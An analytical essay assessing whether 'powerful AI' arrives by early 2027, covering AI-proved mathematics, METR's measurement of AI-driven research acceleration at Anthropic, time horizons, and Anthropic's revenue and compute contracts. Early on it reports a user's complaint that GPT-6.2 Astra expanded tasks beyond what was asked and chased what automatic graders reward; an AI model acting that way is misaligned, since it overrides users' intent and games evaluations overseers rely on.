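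They were also unusually clear assignments, because a Lean statement specifies exactly what counts as success. Most office tasks are vaguer, and Amodei's definition requires the model to ask for clarification when it needs to. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. He also complained that it expanded assignments beyond what he had asked for and pursued whatever an automatic grader would reward. This is one experienced user's opinion, plus his summary of mostly negative feedback from others. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had "more work ahead" to make the new models pleasant to work with.

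A manager can't leave such a system to work alone for a week on a loosely described project, however clever it is. METR's time horizons would not capture much of this weakness, because they are measured mostly on software tasks with clear goals.

### Physical tools, speed and copies

None of the mathematical results required a model to operate anything physical. To control robots and laboratory equipment, a model has to be connected to them, but it also has to notice when a sample is contaminated or a machine has jammed, which is harder. Success at proofs doesn't show whether a model can do this.

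Models already read and wrote fast enough to meet the definition in 2024, and Anthropic now sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast as its normal one. Models are also faster than people at some difficult work. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it, a job that could take a team of people months or longer. *Napokon računalo koje*, on the Croatian site Monitor.hr, reports that the results in OpenAI's October release took about three hours of reasoning on average.

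The largest collaboration among these projects was OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which involved 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. This is good evidence that many copies can work usefully on one problem, but Amodei wrote "millions", which is at least 100 times as many.

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could afford to run a million copies. Suppose one copy writes a page of about 700 tokens (pieces of words) every 20 seconds, all year. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million tokens of output, that costs about $44,000. A million copies would cost about $44 billion a year, a little over half of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The text they read would cost extra, but Anthropic's own cost per copy is presumably lower than the list price. The company would still need enough chips to run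 all the copies at once, and models good enough to be worth running.

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | Met for proving theorems; unproven in experimental science and in writing |
| Every interface of a remote worker, used better than the best people | Partly met | High score on one test of computer use, about half on another |
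| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Many hours on precisely stated problems; poor at judging what users want |
| Controls physical tools | Not measured | The proofs and computer tests don't involve any |
| Runs at 10–100 times human speed | Met for reading and writing | Models already did this in 2024 |
| Runs in millions of copies | Not measured | The largest known project here used 10,000 |
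| Copies work together or separately | Partly met | Successful in mathematics; less evidence elsewhere |

Today's models don't meet Anthropic's easier version of the definition either, since it keeps the requirements for breadth and for working alone.

### Two mistakes a judge can make

A model can score very high on a benchmark without having the ability that the benchmark stands for. A benchmark can include only tasks that people know how to describe and grade. Once the leading models get nearly all of those right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure how they do on the tasks its designers left out. Hansen's finding about Navier–Stokes is an extreme example. OpenAI's Lean code passed a very strict check, but the check didn't test whether the accompanying paper explained the same proof. Similarly, a model that has learned to get high scores from automatic graders will do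 better on tests than at work.

The opposite mistake is to treat one visible weakness as proof that powerful AI is far off. After Claude's partial result in August, James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Three months later he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge and Claude had proved it. Maynard had been talking about particular methods and may have been right about them, but it would have been wrong to conclude that AI was nowhere near a proof.

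Some gaps are also much easier to close than others. A developer can add speech to a text model by attaching another model, but nobody knows of a similar component that would give a model good judgement about what its user wants. The definition requires all its properties at once, so either gap would mean that powerful AI has not arrived. However, only the gap in judgement is a reason to think it might take years.

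### What the sceptics can still argue

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, have long argued that large language models generalise poorly beyond their training and don't really understand the physical world. After 2026 it is hard to maintain that such models can't produce anything new, but a narrower version of the argument is stronger. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

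This fits the way developers train the models, since reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks and Lean makes mathematics the most checkable subject. A model can try 650 bad ideas and quickly discard them if it can reliably tell that they are bad. A biologist may need months to find out whether one idea is bad, and a novelist may never know for certain. On this view, the events of November are weak evidence about the other fields on Amodei's list, because we would expect the same results from systems that excel only where checking is easy.

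The best reply is that mathematics at this level needs more than checking. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If the proof contains such an idea and Claude came up with it, the model has some of the originality that sceptics thought it lacked. Mathematicians will need months to find out. If a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who worked for almost 12 years without AI, turns out to be sound, they will also have a human proof to compare it with.

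Even on the sceptics' argument, a system that surpassed everyone at mathematics and programming alone would matter enormously, above all for research on AI itself. But it would not be powerful AI as Amodei or Anthropic defined it, because both definitions require strength in most fields. The sceptics therefore have a good case against arrival by early 2027 and a much weaker one against arrival by 2030. Another mathematical proof would weaken their case less than a major discovery in biology or medicine that a model made largely by itself and that independent laboratories then reproduced.

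## Measuring how far AI research has been automated

For powerful AI to arrive by early 2027, AI would almost certainly have to speed up its own development a great deal. By October 2026 it had begun to do so. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, a speedup few outside forecasters had expected in 2026. But people still ran the research, and continuing at that doubled pace would not produce powerful AI by spring 2027 unless the best models were already very close to it.

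### Why the date depends on self-improvement

In his November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thought the forecast would very probably need some self-improvement loop to come true. The best score on Epoch's index, for example, was on course to reach about 173 by the end of March 2027, or about 177 if the whole industry doubled its pace from that January. If powerful AI corresponds to a score of 190, doubling the pace would bring it forward from June 2028 to September 2027, which is still too late for the forecast.

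So the early date requires the pace to keep rising, with each model speeding up work on the next by more than the previous one did.

### How much of the work does Claude do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research and engineering tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised. Raj describes the levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works with no human involved.

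In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

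Using one copy of Claude to grade another's account of Claude's work is an obvious weakness. If the model tends to overrate AI's part in a project, both copies probably share the tendency. Anthropic could test this with little effort by taking a random sample of the tasks and having the engineers who did them grade them too, without seeing Claude's answers.

The jump from 1% to 26% may also overstate how much changed. If Claude was already doing large parts of most tasks in February, a modest gain in reliability could have been enough for many of them to reach AL4 at once. Another such jump is possible, which makes the index hard to extrapolate. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it reaches about 43% in December and 55% in March 2027. If it instead follows an S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August, it reaches about 79% in December and 96% in March,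 though even then people would still be supervising nearly everything.

The share of tasks Claude does also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work without using any human time, and people did the rest as before, the staff would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude work on together.

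Other internal figures suggest that people's time is now the scarce resource. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents' total working hours passed those of the human staff in March 2026. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, make a decision or approve something. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

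The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* likewise reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. Such a bottleneck can delay progress for a while, and removing it can then release a lot of progress at once. An agent that waits four hours out of five could do five times as much if it no longer had to wait, so a model that people trusted to work unsupervised might add more to Anthropic's research than its test scores suggest.

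Amdahl's law is also why the most striking figure in this area needs careful interpretation. Anthropic asks its models to make a piece of AI training code run faster, and the speed-up they achieve has grown from about 3x to about 52x. If running such code takes up 10% of a project's time, making it 3 times as fast speeds up the project by 7%, and making it 52 times as fast speeds it up by 11%. The later models are far better at the task, but most of the benefit to the project came from the initial 3x speed-up.

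### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

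The researchers measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. From all their evidence, they estimated an acceleration of about 2x, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

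The method fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and a steeper one to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. When there are few models after the break, the result can depend heavily on the date chosen. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows this with figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, changes those rates to 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

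Anthropic gave METR scores for three more models after the break, all unreleased, which finished training between July and October. These scores make it harder to explain the whole change as a single jump at Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz had always doubted that explanation, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he considers it a valid reading of the public models alone but not of the full set. He also lists Anthropic's own recent estimates, which were at least 1.5x in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the one for Haiku 5.5.

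The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks Mythos explains much of the slope, because it came from a much larger training run and such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4x after allowing for that gain. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it.

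Lorica notes that the figure also falls, to 1.4x, when METR includes models from other companies, and that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the researchers analyse the tests. One possible reason for the fall is that Anthropic was partly catching up. A company that goes from second place to first improves faster than the frontier, but only the frontier matters for when powerful AI first appears. Catching up would also help explain why Epoch's public index, which tracks the best model from any company, showed no acceleration between September 2024 and June 2026. The other explanation METR suggests is that Anthropic had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had.

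All of these estimates concern tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may have sped up less. But the tests can also miss progress. For example, scores in mathematics did not accelerate much in the year when AI began solving the subject's most famous problems.

Readers can't check METR's conclusion about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. The remaining evidence is suggestive. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thought none of them could have sustained it for a year.

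Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions, saying that an exact account of the causes would give others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one critic who wrote that the report "is missing too much" and others who doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

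These are fair complaints, but Mowshowitz says METR's staff did not expect to find substantial acceleration. Good evidence supports an acceleration of between 1.4x and 2x at Anthropic. AI probably caused most of it, but for now that conclusion rests largely on the judgement of four people.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company promises to take as its models improve, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the change must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

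In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached that threshold because progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR used the company's private numbers to calculate a factor of 1.97, which is effectively 2. In an amended share prospectus in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez then reported that Anthropic's latest filing put it over the threshold, both on its current pace and on what it expected from its next models.

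Anthropic had reasons both to deny and to claim that it had crossed the line. Crossing it commits the company to expensive security measures. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, and investors would be glad to hear that it had started.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubles a company's rate of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, estimates the difference in three steps.

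1. A model's capability grows with training compute and with better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. If better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times.
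2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up only the researchers raises the rate of discovery by the square root of their speed-up. To discover methods 2 to 3 times as fast, the researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. The easiest discoveries come first. After months of faster progress, each new one takes more work, so the speed-up has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough answer for today is 10x.

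A 10x speed-up, in which researchers do everything ten times as fast, is worth far more than having ten times as many staff, because the larger staff would get in one another's way.

Greenblatt's formula from April 2026 gives a lower figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The formula then implies that the staff work about 4 times as fast. The exponents Greenblatt found plausible give results from about 3 to about 11, so Cotra's estimate is near the top of his range.

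In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model gave a still higher number, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had made a similar complaint, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In Greenblatt's formula, a true 12x gain would make total progress almost three times as fast, which is at the very top of METR's range. The staff are probably overestimating again, though by less than sceptics would have guessed in the spring.

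### Time horizons at the edge of the test

METR's time horizons are the other way to track the automation of research. When Greenblatt wrote in November 2025, the trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at about those levels in May 2026, about seven months early.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers any higher measurement from its current tasks unreliable, so nobody can say how much longer than 16 hours the model could work.

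The reason is how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Estimating that length accurately requires many tasks that are shorter and many that are longer. Very long tasks are scarce because timing each one means paying skilled people to work on it for days. If a set contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, solving four of them instead of two would raise a model's success rate on those tasks from 40% to 80%, and could raise its estimated horizon from about 20 hours to several hundred.

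Greenblatt guessed that time horizons on a company's own engineering tasks are half as long as on METR's. If he is right, Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks is equivalent to at least 8 hours, or one working day, on the company's. Under Greenblatt's checkpoints, the timetable required that level in March 2026, so Mythos Preview, which came out in April, was roughly on time. Greenblatt himself had not expected this level until December.

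The June checkpoint required AI to succeed more than half the time at tasks that take an engineer two weeks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which corresponds to a METR horizon of about 160 hours. That is ten times as long as METR's tests can reliably measure, so a model that met the checkpoint could have got much the same result as one that missed it by a wide margin, and METR could have been unable to confirm that the checkpoint had been met.

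The 80% horizon is more useful here, because 3 hours is well within the range that METR can measure. The timetable also had AI succeeding the vast majority of the time in June at tasks lasting a day or two. Greenblatt's conversion halves Mythos Preview's 80% horizon to only about an hour and a half. Reaching 8 or 16 hours from there takes 2.4 to 3.4 doublings. If horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, as they did in 2025, AI would reach that level between late December 2026 and April 2027, six to ten months behind the timetable. The halving is a guess, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be well ahead of that path, but a gap of five times or more is a lot to attribute to a wrong guess.

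| Checkpoint | What the timetable required | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Day-long tasks, more than half the time; engineers 1.8x as fast | Mythos Preview at 8 hours or more after conversion; Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.75x in April | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Two-week tasks, more than half the time; a day or two, the vast majority of the time; engineers almost 3x as fast | No reliable reading at 160 METR hours; about 1.5 hours at 80% success after conversion | Task length unknown; reliability probably missed |
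| September 2026 | Tasks of many months, more than half the time; engineers about 5x as fast | Staff perhaps 3x to 11x as fast in October | Speed-up possibly met; task length unknown |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering | Claude led 26% of AI R&D in August; in October people still did the research with AI's help | Very probably missed |

The last row deals with engineering, while the index covers all AI R&D, so Claude's share of engineering may be well above 26%. That share would still have had to approach 100% within four months. Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn that research advanced mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

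Greenblatt had considered in advance what to conclude if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timetable, as it has been this year. He would move towards earlier dates, and he thought Anthropic should probably move towards later ones. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong, and called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, or between November 2027 and November 2028.

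### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Two months later, METR largely confirmed his account for Anthropic, but dated the acceleration to the previous autumn.

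Under a stricter definition, it has not begun. When Anthropic introduced its index, it reserved the term for a model that builds its successor with no human help, which would mean AL5 in every part of the research. None of the research it measured was at that level in August. McCandlish said in November that, in METR's view, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

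Both statements are true, and the difference between them matters less for the date than it seems to. METR had already objected, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company was overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. That is roughly what happened. The pace of research can double while people remain involved in every project, and in principle it could double again without removing them.

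Rodriguez describes that as two years of progress in one year, then in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. If the first of those steps ended in October 2026, the rest would take one more year in total, so progress would become explosive in about October 2027. Cotra's simple extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the "AI 2027" scenario, now writes that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

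On that path, Anthropic would make as much progress by April 2027 as it used to make in two years, about 31 points on its index. If Epoch's scale is comparable, that gain would take the best models from about 167 to nearly 200, and powerful AI by the end of April would be quite plausible. The forecast could therefore come true without any unforeseen discovery.

The forecast does require the rate of progress to double again almost at once. By Cotra's first two steps, progress at four times the old rate would require researchers to work 30 to 49 times as fast as they would without AI, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. Today they work perhaps 10 times as fast, and possibly only 4. METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months, but it was not confident in its finding that there was no clear bottleneck. A growth rate averaged over the past year also can't show whether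 progress was still speeding up at the end of that period.

Greenblatt's earlier odds suggest that the forecast will still be hard to meet. In November 2025, he considered a scenario in which 2026 kept to the timetable through June, with engineers working three times as fast and AI usually completing tasks of several weeks. Even then, he gave about a 20% chance of fully automated AI research before May 2027 and about a 15% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. AI probably fell short of that June checkpoint, at least on reliability. METR's report is a reason for higher odds than his old numbers suggest, but Anthropic's redactions make it unclear how much higher.

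## Reading Anthropic's spending and revenue as evidence

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The contracts are weak evidence that its leaders expect powerful AI by early 2027, though a company preparing for it might well sign them. Less than a tenth of the money falls due before October 2027, and customers already pay Anthropic about as much as that portion in a year for models that don't meet the definition of powerful AI.

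### Why not buy far more compute?

In the February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute. Patel argued that a system able to do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected one in a year or two should want the biggest data centre available. Amodei had instead been stressing that Anthropic bought compute more responsibly than its rivals. Patel thought this caution made more sense for someone who expected such a system later.

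Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure of the revenue. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after a "country of geniuses" existed, though it could take as long as five. But a company has to order its compute a year or two before using it.

Amodei's example started from Anthropic's own growth. Its run rate (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) had risen about tenfold a year, reaching $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. Booked revenue was lower but grew about as fast, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Two more years of tenfold growth would bring the run rate to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and in theory Amodei could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match. Over five years, that order would commit Anthropic to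 spending $5 trillion. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

A simpler example shows why fast growth makes a small forecasting error dangerous. Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue this year and orders compute two years ahead, planning to spend 60% of its revenue on compute, which is close to Anthropic's share in 2026. Growth then comes a year late, so the company's revenue in the second year is only what it had expected in the first.

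| Growth planned per year | Revenue expected in year two | Compute ordered for year two | Revenue if growth is a year late | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | $1,000bn | $600bn | $100bn | $500bn |
| 5x | $250bn | $150bn | $50bn | $100bn |
| 3x | $90bn | $54bn | $30bn | $24bn |

If *g* is the planned yearly growth multiple, *c* is the share of planned revenue meant for compute, and revenue stays flat, the shortfall is (*cg* − 1) times actual revenue. With *c* at 0.6, planning for threefold growth leaves a shortfall of 0.8 times a year's revenue, which a company with rich backers could borrow. Planning for tenfold growth leaves a shortfall of five times a year's revenue, before salaries, and nobody would lend that much to a company that had just missed its target by 90%.

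Patel objected that if big companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could put them to work on AI research. Amodei asked whether, given diminishing returns, $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor was buying that much, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

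Patel's objection to slow diffusion is a good one, because a system that meets Amodei's definition could write and sell software without waiting for a bank's legal department to approve it. But Amodei's own odds on the date were enough to justify his caution, even without slow diffusion. He had just given even odds for one to three years, so a company that ordered compute for a country of geniuses in mid-2027 would have it a year or more too early about half the time.

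His caution is therefore consistent with what he told Patel. It is harder to reconcile with the words "we expect" on Anthropic's website, unless the company also expected powerful AI to earn little at first.

Patel concluded that Amodei's spending would also make sense for someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, and added that it was hard to see AI revenue not reaching the trillions before 2030. Anthropic was earning about $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports a source's figure of $50 billion for OpenAI. Together they would need to grow about 2.4-fold a year to pass $2 trillion by the end of 2029. Both have been growing faster than that without powerful AI, so the revenue prediction could come true even if the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 fails.

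### Revenue in the prospectus

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from 201%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

The prospectus also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but little of it came from running the business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge on loans that investors can swap for shares. The loans became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accountants must record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. The operating loss, which covers running the business, was $693 million.

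The fourteenfold growth took place over the whole past year, and most of the increase came early. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth kept up for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | $11.56bn | 144% | About 36-fold |
| July to September | $16.96bn | 47% | About 4.6-fold |

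Mowshowitz, writing before the final figure was out, used a reported $16.8 billion, up 45%, which compounds to about 4.4-fold a year. By either figure, growth had fallen just below fivefold a year. Amodei had said that fivefold growth would ruin a company that had ordered compute for tenfold growth, so Anthropic might now be in serious trouble if he had done what Patel suggested.

One slower quarter is not a trend, and the cause is unclear. Mowshowitz blames a run of less popular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic also ran short of compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), it books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand exceeded that capacity, so it bought another $5 billion worth at short notice and much higher prices. To the extent that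 the shortage held sales back, the slowdown doesn't mean customers were losing interest. As of its 2 November amendment, Anthropic had not disclosed October's revenue, which might have helped to settle this.

Growth for the full year will look very high whatever the cause. Even if fourth-quarter revenue only equals the third quarter's, Anthropic's revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, nearly 11 times the 2025 total. In January, a reader could truthfully say that tenfold growth had continued for another year, even though the latest known pace of growth was less than half that.

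The revenue is also less certain than the compute bill. Five customers supply about a quarter of the revenue, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Many customers can reduce their spending or leave at any time, but Anthropic can't do the same with most of its suppliers.

### The company's own projections

Anthropic's revenue has beaten the projections it gave investors. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported the earlier projections, and Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* (2026) reported the one from May.

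| When reported | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Sales of $4.2bn in 2025 | $4.59bn |
| December 2025 | Run rate of about $26bn in 2026 | About $68bn, from third-quarter revenue |
| Late 2025 | Profit in 2028 | First operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 ($974m), then a loss of $567m |
| May 2026 | Second-quarter revenue of $10.9bn and operating profit of $559m | $11.56bn and $974m |

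Anthropic's revenue forecasts were too low, whereas Amodei's predictions about code were too optimistic and came true later than he said. In 2025 the company told the public to expect powerful AI by early 2027 and told investors to expect a revenue run rate of about $26 billion in 2026. Someone who sincerely believed both must have thought that powerful AI would arrive at the very end of that period or take a long time to bring in much revenue.

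Anthropic may not have sincerely held the second view. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that AI companies deliberately understate their revenue projections, so that they can beat them and because most people would not believe the real numbers. If so, the projections aren't evidence about timelines. The actual revenue still shows that models well short of powerful AI can bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with sales like these has good reason to order a lot of compute even if it thinks powerful AI is a decade off.

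Amodei's theory of profit supports this reading. He told Patel that an AI company has to choose how much compute to buy before it knows the demand, so it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. In his example, a company buys $100 billion of compute, uses half for research and earns $150 billion from the other half. If demand is higher than expected, chips move from research to serving customers and profit rises. By this logic, the operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 means that Anthropic had ordered too little compute. The third-quarter loss doesn't contradict this, since it came from the expensive extra capacity and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

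### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's spending commitments because they count different things. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) counts at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases of compute and infrastructure. Muppidi and Hirsch report a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers. Anthropic gave $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later.

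Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). The commitment is firm, but it averages only $11 billion a year, or about two months of Anthropic's present revenue.

The agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, look larger but bind Anthropic much less. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that their total of $120.5 billion is a ceiling on spending up to the end of 2029. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave both agreements by the end of June 2027, after paying at most about $22 billion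 from December onwards.

The first date on which Anthropic can give notice to SpaceX falls inside the forecast window, so Anthropic will have the chips if powerful AI arrives on time and can give them up if it doesn't. But SpaceX, which makes the rival model Grok, can also end the agreement. A company convinced that powerful AI was months away would badly want to stop a competitor from taking back the data centre at that moment. Anthropic may have tried and failed to get better terms, or it may have thought that removing the risk wasn't worth paying for.

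The payment dates are more informative than the total. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and about $447.5 billion in all before the end of 2030. The other half of the total falls due later, with some commitments running to 2045. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, payments average about $116 billion a year. If compute takes 60% of revenue, that spending fits a company with revenue of about $190 billion a year, less than three times Anthropic's current level.

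This matches what Amodei told Patel, that he was preparing for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, not trillions. The $895 billion total will grow, because Anthropic will sign more contracts for 2029 and 2030 and already plans to spend another $125–150 billion on Google's chips and over $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD.

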